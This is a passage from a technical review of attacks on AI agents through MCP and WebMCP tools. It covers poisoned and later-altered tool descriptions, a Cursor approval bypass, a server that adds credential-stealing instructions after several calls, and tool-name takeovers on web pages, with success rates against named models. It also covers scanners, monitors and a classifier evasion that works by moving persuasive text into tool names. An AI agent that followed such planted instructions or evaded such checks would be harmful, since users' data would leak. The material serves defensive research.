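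A tool can also change through its dependencies. `postmark-mcp` listed five libraries and accepted any later release of each, up to the next major version. A malicious release of any of the five could have entered a new installation while `postmark-mcp` stayed at the same version. The publisher did not need this route because he controlled the package, but an outsider who took over one of the libraries could have used it against many servers at once.

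### The Cursor flaw

In the WhatsApp and Postmark cases, the client had no record of what the user had approved. Cursor did keep a record, but *CVE-2025-54136* (Charikov, Zaikin and Vanunu, 2025) describes a flaw in how Cursor handled configuration files stored inside a project. Each entry in such a file has a name, a command that starts an MCP server, and the arguments for that command. Cursor asked the user to approve a new entry once and tied the approval only to the entry's name.

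Programmers often share project folders, so an attacker could be anyone able to edit the project:

1. The attacker adds an entry with a harmless command.
2. A colleague opens the project and approves the entry.
3. The attacker keeps the entry's name and replaces its command.
4. Cursor runs the new command on the colleague's machine, without a prompt, each time the colleague opens the project.

This attack is more powerful than a poisoned description because the attacker can run any program directly, without having to mislead a language model. It also requires more access. MITRE's *CVE-2025-54136* (2025), the official record of the flaw, lists write access to the shared project or to files on the victim's machine as a requirement. OpenCVE's *Cursor's Modification of MCP Server Definitions Bypasses Manual Re-approvals* (2025) lists a severity of 7.2 out of 10, which assumes that the attacker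 has high privileges and the victim does nothing further.

Charikov and colleagues reported the flaw on 16 July 2025, and Cursor released version 1.3 on 29 July. When the researchers tested the new version, any change to an entry, even an added space, produced a new approval prompt, so an approval now covers the entry's content as well as its name.

The fix applies only to the configuration file, and a tool can change while its entry in that file stays the same. An entry that gives the address of a remote server does not change when the operator rewrites the tool descriptions. An entry that starts a package without specifying its version does not change when the publisher releases a malicious update.

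### Changes between sessions and within one

The WhatsApp server changed its description between two launches. A client that fetched the tool list at the start of each session would have received only one version per session, so it could have detected the change only by comparing the list with a record from an earlier session. If the description changes between two listings in the same session, the client receives both versions and can compare them without an older record.

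A case from August 2026 shows a change of the second kind. *Deadbugz* (Fogel, 2026) describes a remote server called `productivity-suite` that offered one tool for formatting text and another for summarising it. The server counted each client's tool calls. After the third call, its replies to `tools/list` contained instructions to look for login keys, cloud credentials and other sensitive files, and to hide this from the user. A reviewer who read the two descriptions and tried each tool once would have found nothing wrong.

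The attacker tried to spread the server through pull requests, which are proposed changes to other people's projects on GitHub. One account submitted 23 in 74 minutes on 10 August. Most added the server's address to a project's configuration, and four pointed to a hidden script on the user's machine. When Fogel reviewed them, maintainers had merged none. Nineteen were closed and four were still open. The case is good evidence that someone is trying this technique outside the laboratory, but much weaker evidence that it has succeeded.

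Whether an agent receives the altered list depends on when its client requests it. The server declared that it could announce changes, so a client that responded to such notices could fetch the malicious descriptions in the middle of a task. A developer's blog post, tianpan.co's *The MCP Tool List Grew Mid-Session and Your Agent Called a Tool* (2026), claims that most agent programs request the list exactly once per session, but cites no survey. Such a program would keep the harmless descriptions until the session ended. It might then receive the malicious ones at the start of the next session, if the server still recognised the client and had kept its count. The same server could therefore produce a change within a session for one user and between sessions for another. A client that compared only the listings of the current session would detect only the change within a session.

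The server also changed the prompts it returned. Prompts are ready-made request texts that an MCP server can offer alongside its tools. Comparing only the tool definitions would miss instructions planted in these prompts.

This behaviour breaks a rule in the current Model Context Protocol specification, which had come out two weeks earlier. The specification's page on tools forbids a server to vary its tool list as a side effect of other requests on the same connection. The rule gives a client good reason to distrust a list that changes after a few calls, but the client can't easily distinguish a forbidden change from a legitimate update that happens to arrive then.

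### Rules on renewed approval

The specification recommends that a server notify the client when its tool list changes, but it does not require the client to ask the user for approval again. Rashidi explains that the notice is meant to prompt the client to replace its outdated copy of the list and is unrelated to consent. If a tool's description has been changed to a malicious one, a client that follows the recommended procedure will promptly fetch the new description and pass it to the model.

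Rashidi also tested this, using a reference client and a malicious server with eight techniques for planting instructions. The protocol did not force a new approval for any of them, but only one of the techniques changed a definition after approval. The result for that technique was the same with three independently written server libraries, which supports the view that the gap is in the protocol rather than in one product. In this test the new text was fully readable, and a simple filter that searched for suspicious phrases caught it. The user could also have seen the problem if the client had displayed the definition again.

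The protocol does not specify what clients must do when a tool's description changes, so each client decides. After the WhatsApp demonstration, the programmer Simon Willison called on clients to show users the initial descriptions and alert them to any change. *Why MCP security is different* cites a 2025 finding by Elastic Security Labs that most clients do not ask for approval again when a description changes. In April 2026, *MCP rug-pull attack worries mount* (Mello, 2026) quoted the researcher Nasser Ali Alzahrani making the same complaint about both notification and consent. Fogel was still recommending renewed approval in August 2026. None of these sources is a test of the current version of each major client, so some clients may have improved. Together, the sources suggest that clients generally do not apply a rule as strict as Cursor's rule for configuration files to the descriptions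 that servers send.

A strict rule would have exposed the new WhatsApp description, but not the blind copies in `postmark-mcp`, because the definition stayed the same. It would also interrupt people for harmless changes. Shen and colleagues list consent fatigue, in which users approve requests out of habit, as a threat to MCP. A client that asks again over an added space may encourage it. Fogel proposes a narrower rule, under which the client should show every change but require approval only before the changed tool can influence a sensitive action. ETDI, a scheme for signing tool definitions, ties approval to a particular signed version.

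The content of an approval prompt matters as much as its timing. In April, when the mail company added an argument for copying in other recipients, a strict client would have asked Dana to approve `send_mail` again. If an attacker rewrote the description in May, she would get a second request for the same tool. If both requests showed only that `send_mail` had changed, she would probably accept the second because she had found the first change harmless. To tell the changes apart, she would need to see the old and new definitions side by side, including the parts her client normally hides.

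## Tools that are replaced during a session

In most rug pulls, whoever controls the tool's publisher or server makes the change. On a web page that uses WebMCP, however, an outsider's script can take over a tool that the site registered, possibly while an agent is working on the page. Lee and colleagues call this mid-session tool injection in *WebMCP Tool Surface Poisoning*. It resembles the last row of Dana's table, where the implementation behind `send_mail` is replaced between 9:00 and 9:02.

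The compromised third-party script in their threat model can already read the page and send out whatever the user types into it. Taking over a tool therefore adds little at a checkout, where the address and card number pass through the page anyway. But an agent may also be carrying text from the user's mail or an earlier task that never appeared on the page, and it may pass some of this to a tool that requests it as an argument. The WebMCP developers acknowledge in the project's *security privacy questionnaire* that malicious tools can request more personal data than they need.

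### Two ways to take over a name

In what Lee and colleagues call a registration race (C3), the attacker's script registers a tool, such as `checkout`, before the site's own script registers one with the same name. Because the first registration of a name wins, the agent sees only the malicious tool. The Web Machine Learning Community Group has a browser test for the same outcome with tools declared in HTML forms, where only the first of two tools with the same name counts. The attacker finishes before the session starts. The site's owner can easily detect the problem by logging the error when a registration fails, but the agent doesn't receive that error.

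In a triggered replacement (C1), the attacker's script waits until after the site has registered its tool and a trigger condition is met, then cancels the tool and registers a malicious one under the same name. A page can supply a cancellation signal when it registers a tool. According to Klepper and Beaufort, this signal is a standard browser object called an `AbortSignal`. Whoever holds the matching controller can send it.

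Lee and colleagues assume that the attacker can reach the controller. A site can make the attack harder by keeping the controller in a private variable, but a hostile script that loads before the site's code can still alter the browser functions that code relies on.

WebMCP's designers had already dealt with an easier way to remove tools. An early proposal from the Web Machine Learning Community Group included a method, `provideContext`, that cleared all tools before adding new ones, so any script on the page could remove the site's tools with one call. The minutes of the group's March meeting, W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026), refer to an agreement that nobody should be able to unregister a tool they did not register. That principle addresses C1 but not C3, because the attacker in C3 doesn't remove any tools.

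### How often the attacks succeeded

Lee and colleagues gave agents four tasks, each requiring three tools in a fixed order. The tasks were to save a research article to a knowledge base, email a sales report to managers, pay for a shopping cart using a coupon, and update a graphics driver. An attack succeeded if the agent called the malicious tool and task data reached the attacker's server. The malicious tool sent data as soon as the agent called it, so in practice the success rate is the rate at which agents called that tool.

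Besides the two takeovers, the researchers tested three attacks that rely on misleading definitions. In C2, an extra tool's description contained an instruction to call that tool before a legitimate step. In C4, a similar instruction came near the start of a 1,203-word description padded with text about compliance standards. C5 combined a misleading description with an annotation marking the tool as read-only.

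| Attack | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Average success | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1, triggered replacement | 100% | 100% | 82% | 94% | 18% |
| C3, registration race | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 17% |
| C2, instruction in description | 78% | 38% | 62% | 59% | 81% |
| C4, long description | 35% | 0% | 72% | 36% | 85% |
| C5, description and read-only hint | 78% | 35% | 70% | 61% | 85% |

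A model that chose the right tool name still called the attacker's function, so the takeovers rarely failed. With C2, C4 and C5, the legitimate tools were still available, and the attack worked only if the model accepted an extra step.

This also explains the difference in completed tasks. In C1 and C3, the malicious tool replaced a tool the agent needed but did not do that tool's work. In the logs, agents stalled at the first step. In the other three attacks, the malicious tool was an extra one, so the agent could call it and then finish the task with the real tools.

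The researchers acknowledge that the low completion rates result from how they built the malicious tool. An attacker who knew what the original tool returned could send back a plausible success message, and the agent would continue. Users therefore can't rely on failed tasks to detect a takeover.

Lee and colleagues also tested an extra tool with a neutral name and description (C6). No model ever called it, and agents completed 81% of tasks. Completion was just as high with the misleading descriptions in C2, C4 and C5. Lee and colleagues do not draw this comparison, but it suggests that these attacks did the user no visible harm.

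In later experiments on similar tasks, Lee, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *WebMCP-Phalanx*, found that an attack can make an agent look more reliable. Agents completed 61 of 80 tasks with no attack and 66 of 80 with a malicious description present, so completion rates alone would not reveal the attack. The researchers attribute the increase to the checkout task, where the malicious tool's name guided the agent through more of the workflow.

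Lee and colleagues are less clear about C5, which they define in one place as a combination of name takeover and misleading description but label in their results as a description plus a read-only hint. The results fit the label better, since a takeover should have pushed the success rate towards 100% and reduced completion. C5 also did barely better than C2, which suggests that the hint added little to the existing instruction.

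Each single-model figure seems to come from 40 runs, the number the researchers give for Claude under C4. With so few runs, Claude's 38% for C2 is compatible with a true rate of about 25% to 50%. The gap between takeovers and misleading descriptions is too large for chance to explain, but chance could explain the ranking of C2 and C5.

### Wording and model choice

Several variants of the attack succeeded less often, which shows how much the wording matters. When the description claimed official authority, with a tag such as "[REQUIRED]" at the front, the success rate fell to 17%, and Claude never called the tool. The rate was 13% when the description presented the tool as a prerequisite for a legitimate one, and 39% when the tool had a plausible office name.

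Lee and colleagues attribute the 39% to the name alone, but their example, `report_formatter`, also has a description warning that unformatted reports may display incorrectly. The name and the warning probably worked together. A mild warning about a practical problem seems to influence these models more than a claim of official policy does.

The researchers also ran the attacks on two older models, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Both takeovers succeeded every time, as they did on the newer GPT and Claude models. Claude's rate for misleading descriptions under C2 fell from 75% on the older model to 38% on the newer one, while GPT's rose from 72% to 78%.

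All three newer models are older than the current generation. Poisoned tools seldom worked against the newest Claude models in Shaikh and Montaruli's July tests, so C2 might succeed less often against them. There is less reason to expect improvement against C1 and C3, because a better model will still choose the tool with the right name.

### When the replacement has to happen

To find out whether timing matters, Lee and colleagues repeated C1 with the replacement at four fixed points:

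| Point | When the attacker replaces the tool | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| P1 | Before the agent starts work | 100% |
| P2 | After the agent's first `listTools()` request, before the model chooses a tool | 0% |
| P3 | After the model has chosen, before the call goes out | 0% |
| P4 | After the first call | 0% |

The paper concludes that the attacker must replace the tool before the agent first calls it. This can't be the whole explanation, because P2 and P3 also come before the first call. The results change between P1 and P2, and the agent first requests the tool list between those two points.

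A snapshot of the tool definitions would not by itself stop a later change from taking effect. The malicious tool has the same name as the original, so a model using the old list would still call the tool by that name. If the client looked up the name on the page at the time of the call, it would find the attacker's function, and P2 and P3 should have succeeded nearly as often as P1.

Something must therefore have prevented the call from reaching the new function. The client may have kept a link to the old function along with the old definition, or the call may have failed because the original tool no longer existed. Task completion would help distinguish these explanations, since it should stay normal if the old function ran and drop if the call failed, but Lee and colleagues report only attack success for this test.

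Their second timing test complicates matters further. It covered the three attacks that use misleading definitions, with different injection points because these attacks depend on what the agent already knows:

| Point | When the malicious tool appears | C2 | C4 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | Before the agent receives any sensitive data | 82% | 38% | 68% |
| S2 | After it receives sensitive data, before the final action | 62% | 12% | 55% |
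| S3 | Immediately before the final action | 28% | 0% | 30% |

The researchers say earlier injection works better, probably because an agent near the end of its task has little reason to add a step. They treat S3 as a negative control, where the attack should fail, but two of the three attacks still succeeded there in more than a quarter of runs.

By S2 and S3, the agent should already have used at least one tool to obtain the data. It then called a tool that had only just appeared, so it must have received an updated tool list. A single snapshot of the tools, kept for the whole session, cannot explain both sets of results unless the two tests handled the list differently.

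One explanation would fit both. Suppose the client fetches the tool list again before each of the model's decisions and executes each call against the list the model used to make it. Suppose also that C1 targeted the first tool in the workflow, which the agent needs only once. A replacement at P2 or P3 would then miss that call, and one at P4 would come too late. The agents tended to stall at the first step, which supports the assumption about the target.

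If this explanation is right, the zeros are less reassuring than they look. In the shopping task, the agent reads the cart, applies the coupon and then pays. An attacker who replaced the payment tool after the first step would do so after P4 but before the agent had called that tool. The results at the four timing points do not rule out such an attack.

#### Where the 94% belongs

Lee and colleagues stress that C1 in the main experiment differed from P1 because the agent began normally and the tool was replaced when a trigger condition held. They also say that the high success rate depends on the trigger coming before the first legitimate step. That puts the main attack between P1 and P4, but both points they tested in that interval had a 0% success rate.

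The trigger may have fired after the agent started but before its first list request finished, a period the timing test did not cover. Or the client in the main experiment may have fetched the list again after the trigger. The researchers do not state the trigger condition, so readers cannot tell with confidence where the 94% result falls on their timeline.

This limits what the study shows about replacement during a session. The clearest evidence of successful takeover comes from C3 and P1, where the malicious tool was in place before the agent first read the list. When the takeover definitely came after the first listing, the measured success rate was zero. The evidence for mid-session attacks is stronger for new tools with misleading descriptions, which still worked at S2 and S3.

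In the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft, a browser's built-in agent learns about a page through an "observation", a snapshot that includes the page's tools. The draft doesn't specify when a browser should take one, so the timing may differ between browsers. A browser that takes them often will detect a replaced tool sooner, but may also pass the attacker's definition to the model sooner.

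The zeros at P2 and P3 also do not apply to MCP, where the server determines which code a call runs, regardless of which tool list the client has.

### Watching the list for changes

A monitor that saves the tool list only once, at the start of a session, is poorly suited to detecting either takeover. In a registration race, it saves the attacker's tool as the reference, and in a triggered replacement, it saves the right tool but doesn't check the list again. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* (2026) reports this limit in the system it presents, which records each MCP server's tool list once per session and so can't detect later changes.

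Fetching the tool list repeatedly would help only if the attacker changed something visible, and a replacement tool can copy the original's definition exactly. The `toolchange` event provides slightly more information because it fires both when a script removes a tool and when a script adds one. A page could therefore record that one tool disappeared and another with the same name replaced it.

Legitimate sites will also remove and re-register tools. At the March meeting, according to W3C, Victor Huang predicted that removing tools would be common on sites that change their contents without loading a new page, such as a shop that moves the customer from cart to payment. An alarm for every such change would go off constantly on these sites. To be useful, it would need to identify which script made the change.

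### Origin binding

Lee and colleagues tested a defence that recorded each tool's origin at registration and rejected any later registration of the same name from a different origin. An origin is the combination of protocol, host name and port that browsers use to tell one site from another. Their separate defence against misleading descriptions intercepted calls to third-party tools and restricted the arguments those tools could receive.

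The success rates of all five attacks fell to 0%, and agents completed about as many tasks as in the baseline. Agents still called the target tool in most attempts, but no data reached the attacker's server. Restricting arguments is attractive because it can prevent a leak even after the description has misled the model.

The result for takeovers needs more caution. The rule makes sense for C1 because the site registers its tool first, so the defence can record the rightful origin from that registration. If it keeps the record after the tool has gone, it can compare origins when the attacker tries to register the same name from elsewhere.

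In C3 the attacker registers first. A defence that relied only on the order of registrations would record the attacker as the owner and reject the site's own tool, which is no improvement on the draft specification's existing refusal of duplicate names. To stop C3, the defence must have a record before any script runs that `checkout` belongs to the site, or it must treat the attacker's origin as untrusted from the start. The description of the defence includes neither condition, though the 0% result implies that the test supplied one of them.

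The defence also relied on the attacker's script having a different origin from the site's. Lee and colleagues could give it one because they simulated origins in the client that connected the agent to the page. A real browser would treat both scripts as part of the same page, as Barth explains in a draft of the internet standard on web origins, so the rule against a different origin would never apply.

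#### What a browser would need to know

In August, the same team (Lee and colleagues) reached this conclusion in *WebMCP-Phalanx*. They added trust labels to tools, based partly on whether each tool had a valid registration. The labels did not reduce attacks through malicious descriptions, which succeeded in 71 of 80 runs with labels and 69 of 80 without. Every script that registers a tool on the page gets a valid registration, so the attacker's tool received the same label as the site's.

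A defence that does not depend on identifying anyone worked better. When a script registers a tool, the browser gives it an unforgeable token, and only a script that presents the token can remove or overwrite the tool. Attacks of those two kinds succeeded in all 20 runs without the token and in none with it. The token blocks the mechanism behind C1 even if both scripts have the same origin, but a site that leaks its token loses the protection.

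Tokens do not solve C3, because an attacker who registers a name first receives a valid token for it. The researchers list this as a remaining limitation and ask for two additions to WebMCP. First, the browser itself should report which script registered a tool, because a script on the page can fake this information. Second, the site should declare which scripts it trusts, much as it can already list permitted script sources in a Content Security Policy.

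Together, these additions could provide a statement of ownership before the race begins, which origin binding lacks in C3, but the researchers have tested neither. Even a correct declaration would not help if the compromised script came from a supplier on the trusted list. Many sites also merge outside code into their own script files, so the browser would have no separate script to report.

A client could instead pin each tool name to the script that owned it on an earlier visit. This works only if the earlier visit was not compromised, and the client still needs a way to tell scripts apart.

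#### Removing the tool may not end the attack

The August experiments also show why restoring the right tool is not always enough. In one test, a tool on the first page returned text directing the agent to make a bank transfer. The agent then moved to a second page, and the defence removed the tool. The text was already in the agent's conversation history, so the attack still succeeded in 70% of runs, compared with 80% when the tool remained.

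The attack stopped only when the defence also marked the removed tool's earlier output as untrusted. With that addition, the attack never succeeded and agents completed every task. A client that detects a replaced tool during a session therefore needs to deal with all of the tool's earlier output as well as the tool itself.

### Limits of the experiments

Both studies used a polyfill, a JavaScript imitation of a feature that the browser does not yet provide. In the June study, the agent ran outside the browser and reached the page through a client that the researchers supplied. The timing results depend heavily on how that client stores tool lists and carries out calls, so they are the results most likely to change in Chrome's own implementation. The registration race is less likely to change, because the draft specification includes the rule that the first registration wins.

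Lee and colleagues used four tasks and three models, and they did not test whether real users would notice an extra tool call. They recommend four kinds of defence and implemented two. The other two are having the agent check that a tool is unchanged before calling it, and logging every registration, removal and call. The check is more directly relevant to C1, since it would compare the tool being called with the one on which the model based its plan.

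### What Chrome recommends

Chrome publishes separate advice for site owners and agent developers. Chrome for Developers (2026) recommends that site owners use three hints in a tool's definition to indicate whether its output may contain untrusted content, whether a call has serious consequences, such as a payment, and whether the tool only reads data. A site can also list the other origins that may see a tool, and Chrome advises listing only origins the site trusts.

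According to Chrome, an embedded frame from another origin cannot register tools unless the site explicitly allows it. At the March meeting, Johann Hofmann questioned whether frames should be able to register tools, and raised the possibility that an advertiser could present its own tool as the real checkout tool. The group resolved to explore requiring both the page and the frame to agree.

These controls give a site owner a practical reason to keep advertising in a frame from another origin. They would not restrict the same advertising code if it were loaded as a script in the page. Chrome's advice to site owners covers other sites and frames, but not scripts that a site loads into its own page.

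Chrome also suggests keeping descriptions under 500 characters. The padded description in C4 was many times longer, so an agent that rejected anything over the limit would have stopped that attack. Truncating the description would be less safe, because the malicious instruction was in roughly the first 40 words. The shorter instruction in C2 could fit within the limit.

For agent developers, Chrome recommends several layers of protection:

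- limiting the agent to origins that are relevant to the task
- asking the user to confirm actions
- scanning tool descriptions and outputs with a classifier, a program trained to recognise hostile instructions
- having a second model, called a critic, compare each planned call with the user's request
- marking untrusted output so that the main model treats it as data

Chrome tells developers to assume that a tool changes something unless its description or read-only hint clearly indicates otherwise. The tool's author controls both, so a malicious author can mark a tool as read-only to avoid the confirmation step. The WebMCP developers acknowledge in their *security privacy questionnaire* that the hint may cause an agent to skip that step. An agent would be safer if it accepted the hint only from tools it already had other reasons to trust.

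Most of these layers work better against misleading descriptions than against takeovers. If an attacker's `checkout` tool copies the site's definition, it contains no hostile text for the classifier to detect. The critic receives a sensible call with the right arguments, and the user is asked to confirm the purchase they requested. Limiting which origins the agent can access doesn't help either, because the malicious function is on the correct page and can send the data out from there. Chrome's advice to include personal data only when a tool strictly needs it would reduce the loss, but a checkout needs an address and a payment method.

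The classifier also has to finish before the agent acts. In the August tests, Lee and colleagues used a second model without tool access to inspect tool descriptions, and it stopped all 80 standard attacks. An attacker who knew that model's instructions then got 15 of 16 malicious descriptions past the defence by moving the persuasive part into the tool's name. The name led the main agent to call the tool before the inspection was complete. The researchers recommend holding every call until the classifier has inspected all names, descriptions and schemas.

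WebMCP's design may still change, according to Chrome's overview, updated on 7 October 2026. The browser object that holds the tools has moved from `navigator.modelContext` in the June experiments to `document.modelContext` in Chrome's current examples. Chrome also points to an unfinished discussion about managing consent between the parties on a page.

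## Inspecting a tool before it is trusted

When Dana's client first received the definition of `send_mail` on 10 March, it had no earlier version for comparison. Inspection means judging a tool at that point from its text, its code or its behaviour in a trial. It suits tools that are malicious from the first listing, since they never had a clean version to compare against.

Detectors that compare a tool's responses with stored ones, such as *ProbeID* (2026), also depend on a sound first inspection.

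There are four main ways to inspect a tool, listed here from cheapest to most expensive:

| Method | Input | Decision rule |
|---|---|---|
| Human review | Whatever the client displays, usually the name and description and sometimes the arguments | The user accepts or refuses |
| Pattern matching | The definition, and sometimes the code and configuration | Flag the tool if any text matches a listed pattern |
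| Classification by a language model | The definition, and sometimes the code | Flag the tool if the model judges the text malicious |
| Code analysis or trial execution | The server's code, or its responses to test calls | Flag the tool if it does something dangerous or something its description doesn't cover |

A method's detection rate is the share of malicious tools it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless tools it flags.

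### Human review at approval

Many clients ask for approval anyway, so human review requires only the user's attention. Dana can also judge whether she needs the tool and whether she has heard of its publisher. However, a client can show a reviewer something different from what the model receives. *MCP-in-SoS* (2026) summarises user studies in which people widely struggled to identify malicious MCP servers, but it gives no rate to compare with a scanner's.

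*Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) examines how much clients help the reviewer. In its threat model, the attacker runs or compromises an MCP server and hides instructions in its tool descriptions. The user may connect without knowing the server is malicious, and tends to approve calls without reading them closely.

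The researchers listed 57 threats to the host and client, the model, the server, external data stores and the server that grants access rights. They gave each threat a total score out of 50 based on damage, ease of reproduction, ease of exploitation, number of users affected and ease of discovery. Tool poisoning scored 46.5, and they call it the most prevalent and impactful client-side weakness. They acknowledge that the scores are subjective.

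In November 2025, seven clients were tested against four poisoned tools. The tools' descriptions contained instructions for the model to read private files, log every use of other tools, show the user a deceptive link, or download and run a script. A result was classed as "partial" if the attack ran but with warnings or limits.

| Client | Safe | Partial | Unsafe | Checks definitions for malicious text | Visibility of arguments |
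|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Desktop | 3 | 1 | 0 | No | Partial |
| Continue | 3 | 1 | 0 | No | Partial |
| Claude Code | 3 | 1 | 0 | No | Partial |
| Gemini CLI | 3 | 1 | 0 | Partly | Partial |
| Cline | 3 | 0 | 1 | Partly | High |
| Langflow | 1 | 3 | 0 | No | Low |
| Cursor | 0 | 0 | 4 | No | Low |

The researchers recommend Claude Desktop and Cline as the most secure. Their results support this only weakly, because three other clients did as well as Claude Desktop, and Cline ran the remote script. They also rate argument visibility in Cline as high, but say elsewhere that users have to scroll sideways in its approval dialog to read long values.

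Claude Desktop didn't check definitions, but it did well because its model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused to follow the instructions. The researchers argue that the choice of client matters more than the choice of model, but they tested the clients with different models. Cursor ran on its default mix of models, Gemini CLI on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Langflow on Claude Opus 4, so some of the gap between Cursor and the others may come from the model. The test also didn't measure how often a person reading the approval dialog would have noticed the attack.

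### Pattern matching on definitions

A pattern matcher compares a tool's text with a list of rules written in advance. *Enterprise-Grade Security for the Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2025) recommends checking descriptions with a strict schema that limits what a definition may contain, regular expressions (formulas that describe strings of text), and YARA rules, which malware analysts use to describe suspicious files. These checks are fast and always give the same answer for the same text.

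The best comparison of scanners is *From Component Manipulation to System Compromise* (Huang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026). It tested them on 134 malicious MCP servers, most of which the researchers built themselves, and 130 harmless ones from public marketplaces. One scanner, MCP-Scan, combines pattern matching with detection of hidden instructions. It caught 58.2% of the malicious servers but also flagged about 39% of the harmless ones, so only 60.5% of the servers it flagged were malicious.

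Many of the false alarms came from keywords that appear in both attacks and ordinary descriptions. Others came from tool combinations that could in theory leak data but never did in the tests. Most of the missed attacks were instructions in a tool's responses, which a scan of the definition does not cover.

Another test used 120 malicious servers that researchers had generated. According to Help Net Security's *When trusted AI connections turn hostile*, one open-source scanner found only four of them. A second scanner caught most of the servers with obviously malicious code or configuration but missed deceptive text and false metadata.

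Because rules match a tool definition's wording rather than its purpose, they may flag an honest mail tool for telling the model to "always" include a recipient. They can also miss a name squatter that copies a legitimate definition.

### Classification by a language model

A language model can detect a hidden instruction even when no rule covers its wording. The scanner gives the model the tool's definition and asks whether any part of it instructs the agent to act beyond the tool's stated purpose. This takes more computation per tool than checking a list of rules, and the answer may vary from run to run.

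Some systems therefore use the expensive model last. *MCP-Guard* (2025) begins with a quick scan for obvious threats, then uses a smaller classifier trained on examples of attacks, and leaves the final decision to a language model. The classifier identified hostile prompts with 96.01% accuracy. That figure combines missed attacks and false alarms, so it doesn't show how many harmless tools a user would have to check.

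Most scanners combine methods. *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security* describes Cisco's MCP Scanner as YARA rules plus a language model acting as judge, and *Unsafe by Flow* (2026) describes Ant Group's MCPScan (a different program from MCP-Scan) as rule matching plus sorting by a language model. Huang, Zhao and colleagues also tested MCPScan, which caught 69.4% of the malicious servers with a false-alarm rate of about 24%. Tencent's AI-Infra-Guard did better, catching 91.0% with a false-alarm rate of about 21%.

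Both scanners tended to treat risky abilities as signs of malicious intent. MCPScan flagged tools that ran system commands or read from a web address supplied as an argument, although many useful tools have to do this. AI-Infra-Guard flagged instructions to the model whether or not they served the tool's purpose.

A classifier that reads only a tool's definition also fails when the definition contains nothing hostile, as with the SEAL tools and the blind copy in `postmark-mcp`.

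### Reading the code

*MalTool* tests whether scanners can find malicious code behind a harmless description. The researchers had language models write 1,300 small malicious tools, 100 for each of 13 behaviours, such as stealing files, deleting records or using up the computer's processing power. A checking program ran each tool to confirm that it worked and rejected any too similar to earlier ones. Commercial models produced working tools at a cost of one to three cents each, despite their safety training.

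The researchers then hid these functions in 5,727 real tools from public marketplaces and kept another 4,846 tools from 1,147 code repositories as harmless examples. They ran six scanners on all three sets. VirusTotal combines many antivirus programs, while Bandit and Semgrep search source code for risky patterns. The other three, including AI-Infra-Guard (A.I.G), use language models to examine a tool's code and description.

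The averages in this table are calculated from the rates that *MalTool* gives for each behaviour and each category of harmless tool:

| Scanner | Missed, small malicious tools | Missed, code hidden in real tools | Harmless repositories flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| VirusTotal | 100% | Over 99% | 0% |
| Semgrep | 99% | 57% | 17% |
| Ant Group MCPScan | 85% | 63% | 36% |
| Cisco MCP Scanner | 70% | 63% | 0.6% |
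| Tencent A.I.G | 59% | 63% | 38% |
| Bandit | 41% | 14% | 63% |
| All six, flagging if any one does | 26% | 8% | 66% |

Antivirus programs look mainly for known malicious patterns, and this code was new. Bandit missed fewer malicious tools than any other single scanner, but it also flagged most harmless repositories.

Surprisingly, most scanners missed fewer malicious functions when the code was hidden in a real tool. The researchers say part of the improvement is accidental, because some scanners would have flagged the real tool anyway. They add that malicious code may also stand out more when the code around it does something unrelated.

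The combined scanner had the highest accuracy, 81.4%. But about 86% of the samples used to calculate this were malicious, so a scanner that flagged everything would have scored higher.

Cisco's scanner is the most practical of the six for routine use, because it rarely flagged harmless code and did well on some serious attacks. It missed only 5% of the small tools that sent the user's request and the agent's activity to an outside server, and 14% when that code was hidden in a real tool. It never detected tools that planted false records in the agent's memory. It might also miss a blind copy like the one in `postmark-mcp`, because the stolen message goes out through the tool's usual mail service, so the code need not contact an unfamiliar server.

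A.I.G caught 91% of malicious servers in the test by Huang, Zhao and colleagues but only about 40% of the malicious tools in *MalTool*. Their test concentrated on attacks that take over a system or steal data, while *MalTool* also includes less noticeable ones, such as those that slow responses or waste computing power. A scanner's detection rate is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attacks were tested.

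All these scanners need source code, so a user of a remote server can only read the tool's definition and try the tool.

### Running the tool in a simulated host

Huang, Zhao and colleagues built Connor, a detector that runs an MCP server in a simulated host and compares the server's behaviour with its description. Connor is designed for servers that run on the user's machine.

1. Connor examines the command that starts the server, and a language model judges whether the command does more than install and launch the program.
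2. Another model call separates the tool's claimed function from any instructions aimed at the agent. The claimed function becomes the standard for later steps.
3. Connor generates ordinary user requests that should lead an agent to call the tool.
4. An agent carries out the requests. It can use the server's tools and 13 built-in ones, which do things such as run commands and read files.
5. After each step, a model compares the agent's actions, and a summary of the code that ran, with the claimed function. It then allows the step, issues a warning, or blocks the server as malicious.

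The researchers chose Claude Sonnet 4.0 as the agent because it had been the easiest model to attack in their earlier tests. This helps in a trial because testers can't see what hidden instructions do if the model ignores them.

Connor takes the claimed function from the tool's own description, so it needs no earlier version of the tool. If the description says that a tool lists tasks and the code searches for cryptocurrency wallets, the mismatch is visible in the first version. However, a vague description gives Connor little to compare the behaviour with.

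Connor detected 91.1% of the malicious servers, about the same as AI-Infra-Guard. Its main advantage was fewer false alarms, as it flagged only two of the 130 harmless servers. The comparison may favour Connor slightly, because the researchers counted only Connor's decisions to block, but counted any alert from MCP-Scan against MCP-Scan.

The detection rate also depends on who built the malicious servers. Connor missed only about three of the 114 that the researchers built themselves, but nine of the 20 that came from other studies. The researchers considered eight of those nine outside Connor's scope because the servers returned false information or leaked only dummy data. That is reasonable for a detector of system takeovers, but false information, such as a wrong stock price, could still harm a user.

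Connor relies heavily on reading the code. Its detection rate fell to 28.4% when it had only the tools' inputs and outputs, without the code summaries. This suggests that testing a remote server, where the code is unavailable, would miss many more attacks.

Running Connor on the whole test set cost $48.60 in model fees, or about 18 cents per server. Setting up servers may be the larger expense. Of 13,526 servers collected from marketplaces, only 1,802 were written in Python or JavaScript and ran without further configuration. Dana's mail server would probably not be among them, because it needs a mail account.

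### False alarms when attacks are rare

About half the servers in the test set were malicious. In a marketplace the share is much smaller, so most alerts may be false even if a detector rarely makes mistakes. If *d* is the detection rate, *f* the false-alarm rate and *m* the share of servers that are malicious, then

share of alerts that are correct = *dm* / (*dm* + *f*(1 − *m*)).

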